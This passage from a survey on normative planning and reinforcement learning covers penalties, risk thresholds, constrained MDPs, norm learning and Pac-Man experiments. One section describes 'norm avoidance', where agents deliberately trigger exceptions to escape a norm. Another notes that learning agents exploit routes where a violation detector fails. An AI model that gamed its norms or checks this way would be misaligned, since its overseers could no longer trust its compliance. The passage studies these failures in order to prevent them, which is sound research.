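The designer presumably meant the budget to cover bad luck on the long road. The merchant instead uses what is left of it on the ore road, where it breaks the rule twice on purpose. The penalty gives the most sensible result here, and any value between about 3 and 400 would give the same one. But with any fixed penalty, the merchant would go back to the ore road if the price of ore rose far enough.

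### The car that stays in the garage

Strict priority keeps the merchant at home even if the risk on the long road is tiny and the possible earnings are large. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every drive risks a collision, while staying in the garage may not, so the best policy under a strict ranking is to ignore the passenger and stay parked. Lower-ranked norms lose their influence too. If the town restored the deadline and ranked it second, the merchant would still stay at home, even though it would be certain to miss the deadline. Something similar happened in Neufeld's 2022 tests, where a strictly ranked Pac-Man never left its starting place.

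An infinite penalty is even worse than a strict ranking. Any chance of an infinite loss makes a road's expected value minus infinity, so the long road, with its 1% risk of breaking the rule, scores no better than the ore road, which is certain to break it. If staying at home also carries some tiny risk, all four options are equally bad. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this "Pascalian paralysis".

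A designer can avoid the problem by stating the norm in terms of things the agent controls. In one version of the car that Svegliato and colleagues tested, the probability of entering a forbidden state must be zero, yet the car crosses the city without difficulty. Its forbidden states are ways of driving, such as going above the speed limit, which the car can always avoid. If collisions were forbidden instead, and every road carried some chance of one, the car could only stay where it is.

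Some moral philosophers take the same approach by forbidding certain intentions instead of certain results. The doctrine of double effect, in its absolute form, forbids intentional harm to innocent people but can allow harm that is only a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he can apparently know that he doesn't intend it to. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, replies that uncertainty remains, because the pilot may be unsure whether the people he intends to harm are innocent. A car can be similarly unsure whether its labels are correct. It can measure its own speed, but it needs a camera or a map to tell whether it is in a school zone, and either can be wrong.

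Huemer distinguishes three attitudes to an act that has a probability p of breaking an absolute rule. Zero tolerance forbids the act whenever p is above 0, which rules out nearly everything people do. Maximal tolerance forbids the act, whatever its benefits, only when p is 1, so the rule hardly ever applies. Horty's stit logic treats risk the same way, so a gunman with a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing has not "seen to it" that anyone is hurt. The third attitude forbids any act whose risk exceeds a threshold t between 0 and 1.

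### Thresholds, and how small risks add up

Choosing a threshold of 1% rather than 2% needs a justification. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that even an absolutist can accept. Suppose someone can't remember whether they promised to help a friend paint her house on the afternoon of a big game. If they did promise, keeping the promise is better than any pleasure and breaking it is worse than any discomfort. If they didn't, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

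Tarsney compares how likely each option is to reach any given level of value. Painting reaches the highest level with probability p, and the game never does. The game reaches 20 or more with probability 1 − p, and painting does so with probability p. When p is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level and more likely to reach some, so nobody has a reason to prefer the game. The argument works without an exchange rate between promises and games. However, under a threshold of one half, a judge could punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney concedes that this seems too lax for serious rules and offers the threshold as a minimum that other principles may raise.

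Even a strict threshold gives little protection if it applies to each step separately. If every step has an independent risk p, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step of a 100-step trip has an independent 1% risk of violating the norm, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole trip at 1%, the limit on each step would have to be about 0.01%, and lower still for a longer trip.

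A risk threshold for each step can also lead an agent to take the more dangerous route. Suppose the merchant may take any step with a risk of at most 1%. One route has a 1.5% risk on a single bridge and is otherwise safe, while another has a 1% risk on each of 100 steps. The threshold rules out the bridge but allows the second route, which leads to a violation on most trips. If the designer then models each step as two, each half of the bridge has a risk of about 0.75%, so the threshold allows the merchant to cross even though the bridge is as dangerous as before.

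### One violation now to avoid two later

A budget for the whole trip avoids this, but it lets the agent choose when to commit a violation. Suppose the merchant reaches a fork where it can either cut through one dangerous area now or enter a valley whose only exits lead through two such areas. A budget of one entry allows the first route and rules out the second. A merchant that minimises its expected violations has to enter the dangerous area at once.

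Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes two ways of treating rights. A person can treat respect for rights as a goal and minimise the total number of violations, even if this means violating one person's rights to prevent several other violations. Or he can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what he may do now regardless of the total. By this test, a CMDP has constraints only in the mathematical sense, because the norm limits a total and the agent may trade one violation for another within that limit.

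Nozick was concerned with violations by other people, which the merchant's cost function doesn't count. Tarsney extends the point to a person's own future violations. On his account of deontology, someone ought not to lie now even if lying is the only way out of a situation in which he would certainly tell five equally bad lies. The normative supervisor for Pac-Man behaves this way because it checks only the current step. At the fork, it would keep the merchant out of the first dangerous area and then let the merchant walk into the valley.

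For a rule about dangerous areas, this refusal looks foolish, and most people would want the merchant to enter once. Refusing is more plausible if the agent can avoid the later violations. For example, a clerk who could be honest tomorrow can't excuse a lie today by predicting that he would otherwise tell two tomorrow. An expected total of violations doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided them.

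### The two-acts argument

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the best-known objection to thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. His moral theory tells him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others and absolutely forbids him to kill anyone innocent. He doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Let the threshold be 10%, and let each skier have an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The argument, with the general principle that Huemer states for step 3, goes as follows:

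1. Shooting the first skier has a 6% risk of killing an innocent person and saves ten lives, so it is permissible whether or not the marksman shoots the second.
2. For the same reason, shooting the second skier is permissible whether or not he shoots the first.
3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other, then performing both is permissible.
4. The risk that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.64%.
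5. This is above the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden, which contradicts step 3.

The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effect of the other. In Huemer's example, either of two cuts would defuse a bomb, but making both would set it off. The skiers' case involves no such interaction.

### The replies and the standards they correspond to

Tarsney rejects step 5. He holds that a threshold applies to each choice separately, and that a combination of permissible choices needs no further test. A shield that caps the risk of each action applies the same standard, and both have the same weakness, since nothing limits the total risk.

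Jackson and Smith test such replies with a further case, in which the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. This looks like a single act with a risk of 11.64%, yet it would be strange if the number of bullets mattered. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could have spared either skier. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and the risk exceeds the threshold, so he may not shoot. He may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. For a robot, the corresponding question is how finely the designer divides its movements into actions.

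Another reply denies step 1. Once the marksman has shot one skier, he has used up most of his permitted risk, so whether he may shoot the second depends on what he has already done. Formally, this is a limit on the probability of any violation in the whole run. Huemer objects that such limits become absurd over long series of acts. Suppose a court may convict only if the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000. Even at this very cautious level of risk, a million convictions would send about 100 innocent people to prison, so at least one wrongful conviction is practically certain. If the limit covers only what each juror has done, a juror who once convicted someone on weaker evidence needs stronger evidence next time. The designer of a delivery robot also has to choose what the limit covers, because a 1% limit for each trip, for each robot's lifetime and for a whole fleet are three very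 different rules.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of the two skiers faces only a 6% risk of being wrongly killed, so neither can object, and their combined risk has no moral importance of its own. On this view, a planner would need a separate risk limit for each person its actions affect. The view also fits the courts, where each defendant's risk of wrongful conviction can be low even though some wrongful convictions are inevitable.

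The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the original problem can return when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer has a stronger objection. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The first act exceeds the threshold for one person. The second kills a million people but exposes each potential victim to only a 10% risk, so the rule favours it. This is a worry for any CMDP with a separate limit for each person, because its optimal policies often randomise, and a lottery can satisfy every limit by spreading the risk of a harm that is certain to occur over enough people.

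Huemer's own solution is to abandon absolute rules. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. A normative restraining bolt treats risk the same way. This avoids the paradox because two equal small risks count twice as much as one, but it also means that a large enough benefit can justify any violation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to keep most of the absolute rule. Suppose the total good of saving lives can never exceed 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large number can justify a risk of up to 10%. A merchant's revenue on one trip also has an upper bound, so its designer can set the penalty by dividing the highest possible revenue by the highest acceptable risk. With a revenue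 of 10 and a risk of 5%, the penalty is 200. The merchant then takes the long road, whose value is 4 − 2 = 2, and would stay at home if the risk on that road rose above 2%. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how much it can earn.

In their 2026 tests on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues found that a wide range of penalties can work. With only the rule against eating ghosts in force, violations and game scores both fell as the penalty rose, and then levelled off. At the best penalty they found, 1,637, deep Q-networks ate an average of 0.0089 ghosts per game, against 3.7 for networks trained without norms, though an absolute prohibition would allow none. Their average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but they won 93% of games instead of 84%, so the norm lowered their scores without keeping them from their main task.

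Some philosophers doubt that multiplying a weight by a probability captures what is wrong with taking risks. A driver who recklessly endangers a pedestrian but misses her may still have wronged her. A restraining bolt would deduct nothing in that case, because it penalizes only actual violations. A designer who agrees with the objection could penalize the risk itself, so that the merchant loses points for choosing a dangerous route even on days when it meets no bandits.

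A last group of replies keeps the strict ranking. In *Moral Priorities under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that such rankings can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his solution involves neglecting very small probabilities. For the merchant, this would mean treating a risk below, say, 2% as zero. The long road and staying at home would then tie on the prohibition, and the long road would win on revenue. The designer still has to decide whether to ignore small risks one step at a time, which brings back the 63%, or only for the trip as a whole. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, a later defence of moral constraints under risk, he argues that the debate has conflated several types of theory, and he proves possibility and impossibility results for them.

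### Limits on whole runs

Engineers have several standards for whole runs that are stricter than an average. Let C be the number of violations in a run:

- An expected budget requires E[C] ≤ d.
- A chance constraint requires Pr(C > d) ≤ δ, so that at most a fraction δ of runs exceed the limit.
- A tail-risk limit caps the average of C over the worst fraction α of runs, which is called the conditional value at risk.
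- An almost-sure constraint requires Pr(C ≤ d) = 1, so that no run exceeds the limit except with probability zero.

These standards can rank the same policies in opposite orders. All three merchants in the next table average one dangerous entry per trip, so under an expected budget either all of them are acceptable or none are.

| Merchant's habit | Chance of any entry | Average over the worst tenth of trips | Most entries on one trip |
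|---|---|---|---|
| One entry on every trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two entries on half of its trips | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten entries on one trip in ten | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

A chance constraint with d = 0 favours the last merchant, which usually keeps the rule but breaks it many times on the trips when it doesn't. The other two standards favour the first merchant. The better standard depends on the norm. If the first breach does all the damage, as when someone betrays a secret, further breaches hardly matter and a chance constraint is suitable. If each entry endangers another person, the designer should worry about the ten-entry trips.

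A planner can turn a chance constraint into an ordinary budget by adding a counter to the state and counting 1 against that budget, without discounting, on the step when C first exceeds d. Later violations don't count against the budget. A merchant limited to a 10% chance of entering any dangerous area therefore has no reason to avoid a second one after entering the first, unless its designer adds a separate penalty for later entries.

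The conditional value at risk has a formula that a planner can use:

CVaR(C) = min over v of ( v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / α )

For a fixed v, the planner only has to estimate the expected number of violations above v. This again requires a running count in the state, and the planner also has to search for the best v.

In the four-route example, with the 1% risk on the long road, the designer could limit the average over the worst 1% of trips to one entry. This excludes the ore road but allows the short road every day, since no trip then has more than one entry. If the designer also keeps the budget of 0.05 entries, the merchant takes the short road on about 4% of trips and the long road on the rest, which still uses up an allowance meant for accidents. A 5% ceiling on the risk of each choice of road would prevent this by ruling out the short road and the ore road, which are certain to break the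 rule. The merchant therefore needs a limit on each choice as well as a limit on the whole run.

For an almost-sure constraint, the planner adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls with each violation:

z(t+1) = z(t) − C(s, a)

and the agent must never let it go below zero. An agent with nothing left behaves more cautiously than one with budget to spare, even in the same place. With d = 0 the merchant stays at home, exactly as under strict priority, and with d = 1 it takes the short road every day.

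Learning agents have had difficulty meeting this standard. PPOSauté adds the remaining budget to the state. It was the least safe of the CRAX methods that took cost into account, even though Tomilin and colleagues tested only whether the average cost was within budget.

### Plans that stop being best along the way

In an ordinary MDP, a plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal if the merchant recalculates halfway. Moshe Haviv pointed out in 1996 that this may not be true when the constraint is on an expected quantity.

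Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and the merchant may average at most 0.5 dangerous entries per trip. In rain, the safe road earns 0 and the dangerous road earns 8. In sunshine, the safe road earns 4 and the dangerous road earns 6. The best plan is to take the dangerous road in rain and the safe road in sunshine, which earns 6 per trip on average and averages exactly the permitted 0.5 dangerous entries.

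On a rainy morning, this plan's expected number of entries from that point on is 1, twice the limit. A merchant that recalculates after looking at the sky, with the same limit of 0.5, would toss a coin to choose between the two roads, in rain or sunshine. Its average revenue would fall to 4.5, and it would still average 0.5 entries. The original plan is better, but justifying it on a rainy day means counting sunny mornings that are no longer possible.

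The planner can stay consistent if it divides the allowance in advance and keeps track of it as it acts, giving the merchant 1 entry for rain and 0 for sunshine. The shields that Heck and colleagues studied need the same kind of advance division. Haviv noted that constraints on each course of events, unlike constraints on expectations, don't cause this inconsistency. They also rule out the profitable plan, because a merchant that may never exceed half an entry can never enter.

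The inconsistency may also be a moral fault, depending on who bears the risk. Suppose a driver goes along on each trip and is in danger whenever the merchant breaks the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dispute among contractualists, who hold that moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject. Some ask what each person could object to in advance. A driver who doesn't yet know the weather has a one-half chance of a dangerous trip, which the limit allows. Others ask what each person could object to after the fact, when a driver who set out in the rain doesn't benefit from another driver's safe trip in the sun.

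## Where the norms, their ranking and the labels come from

So far, the designer has written the merchant's two norms, ranked or weighted them, and marked the dangerous areas on the map. A delivery robot in a real town has no such map, so it needs a camera or other detector to recognise danger. Someone also has to write its norms, or it has to learn them.

### Norms that people write

Most research on normative planning uses norms that people write by hand. Neufeld and colleagues note that many people consider explicit constraints important for responsible autonomous systems, partly because outsiders can audit them. Alcaraz argues that if an agent learns only from data or trial and error, nobody can be sure whether it has learned something malicious, which norm it favours in a conflict, or whether it would break one on purpose.

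Written norms also provide a clear test of conduct, but Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that the test is clear because the designers declare a list of norms to be moral and then measure compliance with it. The agent isn't punished for anything the list omits. The merchant's two norms, for example, don't forbid it to run someone over on the long road.

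A single author may also overlook what matters to other people. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, each stakeholder, such as the user or the manufacturer, is represented by a program called an avatar. The avatars exchange arguments about whether the agent has violated a norm, and one argument can attack another. For example, "a fire truck behind the car needs to pass" might defeat "cars must keep off the pavement". The agent receives the verdict as a violation signal alongside its ordinary reward. Alcaraz admits that the exchange between avatars is still naive, and that many users lack the time or expertise to write down their arguments.

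### Learning a norm from demonstrations

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) gave their Pac-Man agent records of 100 games by a player that followed a rule against eating ghosts, rather than the rule itself. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the player's goals. This method looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best.

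The researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of four events. The program looks for weights whose best policy produces these events about as often as they occur in the demonstrations. The table shows the results. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Event | Actual game reward | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from vegan play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
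| Winning | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The program correctly learned from vegan play that eating ghosts is bad, but it made the norm too strong. Its weights make eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game. The demonstrator was a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 per ghost, which made eating a ghost at most twice as bad as losing. Many different weights can fit the same play, so a ranking learned this way may be wrong even when the norm is right.

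An agent trained on the learned weights almost never ate a ghost and scored 1,269 on average, about 100 points below the vegan maximum. A second agent, trained only on the game's rewards, averaged 1,676. Noothigattu and colleagues then combined the two policies with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best in the current circumstances. At each step the bandit chooses which policy makes the next move, and it receives the payoff

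λ (r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ) (r_R + γV_R(s′))

where r_C and V_C are the reward and long-run value under the learned weights, r_R and V_R are those of the game, and s′ is the next state. The designer chooses λ, which sets the importance of the norm relative to the game.

The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains the sudden change. Eating a ghost earns +200 in the game and a learned reward of about −930, after rescaling to match the game's rewards, so the weighted sum of the two changes sign at a λ of about 0.18. The observed threshold is slightly higher, presumably because the bandit also takes later rewards into account.

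For moderate values of λ, the bandit used the rule-following policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward-seeking policy otherwise. An observer can therefore see which policy is in use, but not why it produced a particular move.

The experiment shows that a program can recover a norm when its designers have already named the relevant event. "Eating a ghost" was one of the four events. The demonstrator had learned from an explicit penalty, and 3% of its moves were random to imitate human error. Because the events don't distinguish ghosts by colour, no number of demonstrations could have taught the agent to spare only blue ghosts.

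Designers can also let people train an agent by giving feedback on its behaviour. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, moral behaviour learned this way doesn't carry over to new environments, and the agent can justify a decision only by pointing out that it maximised the reward.

### Learning norms by watching a community

A newcomer can often work out a town's norms without anyone deliberately demonstrating them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, study this in a Markov game, an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward. Their agents pick apples beside a river, and the apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One norm prohibits agents from moving onto apples in someone else's territory. Another obliges a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty to clean it within 20 steps.

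The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms and otherwise pursues their own interests, so an action that goes against an agent's interests is evidence of a norm. After observing an action a, the learner updates the probability of each candidate norm N by Bayes' rule:

P(N | a) ∝ P(a | N) P(N)

Here P(a | N) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), with the Q-values calculated as if N were the only norm.

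Suppose a newcomer knows what the merchant can earn on each route and believes there is a 1% chance that entering dangerous areas is prohibited, with a penalty of 5 per entry. A merchant without norms would take the long road with probability 0.0024, and one under the prohibition with probability 0.92. If the newcomer sees the merchant take the long road once, the probability it gives to the prohibition therefore rises from 1% to 79%.

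The same sighting also supports norms that don't exist. Suppose the newcomer starts with a 1% probability for another norm, a rule against using the ore road with a penalty of 10. That probability rises to 33% after one sighting and 96% after two. By then the prohibition on danger has a probability above 99% and explains everything the newcomer has seen. But the method updates each norm separately, so the high probability of one doesn't lower the probability of the other.

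Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made mistakes of this kind. It watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate norms, five of which were in force. A norm counted as learned once the learner gave it a probability of at least 95%. On average, it learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it learned were real, so it learned roughly four real norms and nine false ones. It was still much faster than methods that learn norms without a model of the environment, which need millions of steps.

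Some of the imaginary norms came from coincidences. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that, and it inferred that moving was forbidden then. The learner also missed the farmers' real duty to pay their cleaners. Farmers often couldn't catch the cleaners to pay them, and after 300 steps the learner gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4.

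In another test, newcomers replaced agents at the end of a fixed lifespan. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, whereas obligations were not reliably passed on even with lifespans of 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to watch. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. Groups that started without norms developed some shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

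This method can discover customs that nobody has written down, but it equates norms with what nearly everyone does. If every merchant in town crossed dangerous areas, a newcomer would conclude that doing so was allowed, even if the law forbade it. The method doesn't learn a ranking. The designer sets the penalty for each violation, and agents fulfil obligations in the order they arise, so an agent that owed a payment would settle it before responding to a later emergency.

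### Learning the exceptions

Alcaraz reviews about 35 methods developed over the past fifteen years for detecting norms. Some count how often people repeat a behaviour, some look for punishments in records, and some search contracts and messages for words such as "must". Prohibitions are especially hard to detect when nobody enforces them. Several methods look for expected actions that never happen, so they may make the same mistake as the learner by the river.

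His own algorithm, ARIA, takes the norm as given and uses records of past decisions to learn when people treat it as not applying. It produces a graph of arguments that a person can read. In one test on records of dilemmas about which pedestrians to save, two versions of ARIA each predicted the choices with 98.4% accuracy. Both would save two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally, but one version's explanation also depended on the two groups having the same number of children. In the other version, nothing could outweigh the fact that the smaller group was crossing legally.

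The two graphs therefore contain different rules, although they were equally accurate on the test data. Anyone who reads them can see the difference, which is an advantage over a neural network, but someone still has to decide which rule is right.

### From ordinary language to formulas

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could translate legal documents into formal rules, or judge directly whether someone's conduct complies with a norm in plain English. They didn't test either idea. Measuring the accuracy of translations would itself be difficult, because two formulas can both look right and still disagree. For example, "reach the market before sunset" has at least two natural translations:

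| Trip | ¬((¬at market) U sundown) | (¬sundown) U at market |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in daylight | true | true |
| Arrives exactly at sunset | false | true |
| Arrives after dark | false | false |
| Ends in daylight without a visit to the market | true | false |

It would be better to test a model's formula on a range of trips that people had already judged, including unusual ones, than only to compare it with a reference answer. The comparison alone would mark one of these translations wrong without showing how much the difference mattered. Testing on trips would also catch errors like the one in Governatori's first translation of the Privacy Act, where "permitted" became "will eventually happen". A designer could use the same trips to check norms that an agent had learned from observation.

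### Agents that create their own exceptions

An agent can defeat even a correct norm by triggering an exception on purpose, which is called norm avoidance. Alcaraz compares this to the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which he attributes partly to people wanting an excuse to go outside. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence, it can earn more by seeking out orange ghosts.

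Lawmakers can't easily prevent such behaviour in people, because people can lie about their motives and have a right to own a dog for any reason. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should meet a higher standard. Under that standard, an agent shouldn't create an exception and then use it, unless it had to do so to achieve another legitimate goal. Even if something else caused the exception, the agent should follow the norm if it can reach its goal that way.

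To apply this standard, the agent keeps separate Q-values for reward, for compliance, for switching off norms, and for reaching its goals. An exception may last for many steps, so adding up a signal from each step would make an agent on a long route look more responsible than one on a short route. The Q-values for switching off norms therefore record only whether the agent is expected to switch off a norm at all.

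### What a labelling error does

An agent can violate a norm undetected if a label is missed, or be punished for innocent conduct if a label is false. Some of Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man agents see the game only as an image, but they also receive the current states of the norm automata, so the tests don't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

The merchant example shows how much the labels can matter. In this version there is no deadline, and each entry into a dangerous cell carries a penalty of 4. The long road has 20 safe cells, the short road has 9 safe cells and 1 dangerous one, and the ore road has 10 safe cells and 2 dangerous ones. The detector misses 20% of dangerous cells and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. The table shows the value of each road after penalties.

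| Errors | Long road | Short road | Ore road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed dangers only | 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| False alarms only | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

With only false alarms, the merchant switches to the short road because the long road has the most safe cells and therefore the most undeserved penalties. With both kinds of error, it takes the ore road and enters two dangerous areas.

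Systematic errors can be worse than random ones. If the detector never recognises the bandits on the ore road, the merchant learns that this road earns 10 without any penalty. A learning agent tries many routes and keeps the best one, so it is likely to find any route where the detector consistently fails.

A single false label can also affect the rest of a trip. If the detector mistakes something on the road for the market, the automaton for the sunset duty returns to "idle", as if the merchant had already been there. With a 1% chance of this mistake on each step, the duty disappears on about 26% of 30-step trips. One false danger alarm can likewise disable an ordinary safety shield for the rest of the trip.

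The agent's own count of violations won't reveal these errors, because it is based on the same labels. Someone has to check a sample of steps independently, including steps where the detector reported nothing. They also have to check the alarms when danger is rare. If only one cell in a hundred is dangerous, about 86% of this detector's alarms are false.

### When the norms change

How much work a change requires depends on where the norms are stored.

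| Method | To lift a norm | To add a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program with budgets | solve it again | add a constraint, and an automaton if the norm needs memory, then solve it again |
| Shield | remove or recompute the shield | compute a new shield |
| Restraining bolt with one Q-table | retrain the agent | retrain the agent |
| Restraining bolt with a Q-table for each norm | set the norm's weight to zero | train again to learn Q-values for the new norm |
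| Normative supervisor | delete the rule | add the rule, and any definitions it needs |

With a Q-table for each norm, Neufeld and colleagues can also restore a suspended norm by giving it back its weight. The other weights may then need adjusting, which requires solving a linear program again but not recalculating the convex hull, a much slower step. Shields and supervisors need no retraining, although the old policy may still steer the agent toward what is now forbidden, as it did with the power pellets in Pac-Man.

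An agent that learns norms by observation doesn't have to be told when a norm changes, but it may take a long time to notice. Suppose the newcomer has seen the merchant take the long road on ten mornings, and the town then lifts the prohibition on danger. The newcomer would have to see the merchant on the ore road on 14 mornings before it considered the norm more likely to be gone than still in force. Giving less weight to older observations would speed this up, but the newcomer would also forget norms that rarely apply.

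Some changes also require new labels. If the town bans bells near the hospital, someone must provide a way to detect both the bell and the hospital before any of these methods can enforce the ban. To plan around the norm, the agent itself must also be able to perceive the difference the norm depends on. When Neufeld and colleagues permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, the agents trained by PPO ate only 0.73 of them per game, compared with 1.90 for the deep Q-networks. They think this was probably because the input features made it hard for the PPO agents to tell the ghosts apart.

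## From small grids to deep networks and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learn on small maps and keep a table with one entry for every combination of state and action. Each automaton that encodes a norm multiplies the number of states in the product MDP, so the table can grow exponentially with the number of norms.

Some norms add no states in practice. A restraining bolt resets its automata after each violation, so the automaton for "never enter a dangerous area" is always back in "clear" by the next step, and the agent has nothing to remember. A duty with a deadline does add states, since it can be idle or pending. A merchant with a 100-cell map and 20 separate duties with deadlines faces up to 100 × 2²⁰ states, about 105 million, and one more duty doubles the figure. If 50 of the roughly 200 traffic rules in Censi and colleagues' estimate each required the agent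 to remember one yes-or-no fact, the automata alone would have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states.

A neural network needs no table because it calculates the Q-values or action probabilities from a description of the state. Neufeld and colleagues give their networks one input for each automaton state, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. The number of inputs is the sum of the automata's state counts rather than their product, so 20 automata with three states each need only 60 inputs. But nothing guarantees that the network will choose well under combinations of duties that were rare or absent in training.

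### Pac-Man with six sets of norms

Their 2026 tests use a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795, or 995 for a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts. The networks receive 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with the automaton states.

Neufeld and colleagues first ran 12 trials for each set of norms to find out how many training steps it needed and whether a deep Q-network (DQN) or PPO learned it better. They then searched for penalties using the better algorithm. Finally, they trained 20 new policies with each algorithm and tested every policy on 10,000 games. Training new policies matters because the best result among 100 trials is partly luck.

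The vegan and hungry norms are as described earlier. "Vegetarian" is the vegan norm with a permission to eat blue ghosts. "Penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost. In the rows without norms, the table treats eating any ghost as forbidden.

| Norms | Algorithm | Games that break the hungry norm (%) | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won (%) | Average score |
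|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7 | 3.71 | 84 | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 72.7 | 3.64 | 85 | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93 | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89 | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90 | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88 | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12.1 | – | 82 | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6 | – | 83 | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 40.6 | 0.093 | 18 | 44 |
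| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 3.6 | 1.03 | 82 | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 17.3 | 0.206 | 89 | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 4.8 | 0.400 | 86 | 1,194 |
| Hungry, penalty, vegan | DQN | 11.9 | 0.860 | 77 | 856 |
| Hungry, penalty, vegan | PPO | 3.3 | 1.10 | 90 | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm alone, the average score of the deep Q-networks fell by 621 points. This is less than the 742 points that 3.7 ghosts are worth, because the networks also won more games. They earned 87% of the points available to a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts, while the networks without norms earned 83% of the full maximum.

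PPO handled the conflict between the hungry and vegan norms far better than DQN, but the comparison isn't quite fair to DQN because Neufeld and colleagues searched for the penalties with PPO and then used the same ones for DQN. When blue ghosts were permitted, replacing those penalties with an alternative set reduced DQN's violations of the hungry norm from 17.3% to 7.8% of games and the number of forbidden ghosts it ate from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. A search of 100 trials therefore doesn't reliably find the best penalties, even for two obligations and a permission.

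DQN never violated the contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still after eating a ghost, and PPO violated it about three times in 1,000 games. Adding this obligation also made DQN comply much better with the hungry norm and raised its share of wins from 18% to 77%. Having to stand still after eating a ghost gives Pac-Man no obvious reason to eat sooner, so the improvement probably comes from the new penalties added with the obligation.

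### Learning from the screen

In a second version, the deep Q-networks played from the screen image instead of the 83 features. Their input was two consecutive frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale, plus the same automaton states as before. Under the vegan norm they ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than the networks that used features, and won 88% of games. Under the vegetarian norm they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as with features. Scared ghosts turn pale, which makes the two colours hard to tell apart.

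The hungry norm was harder to learn. Networks trained on it alone broke it in 13.9% of games and won only 65%, although in the best trial they broke it in 7.4% and won 86%. When Neufeld and colleagues combined it with the vegan or vegetarian norm, training produced no policies worth reporting. They blame the timing of the penalties. Eating a ghost brings a penalty at once, but failing to eat one brings a penalty only when the score reaches 100, many steps after Pac-Man missed its chance. The network has to connect this late penalty with something it didn't do earlier, while the immediate penalty discourages it from eating ghosts. They hope to adapt potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best.

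### Comparison with methods that plan

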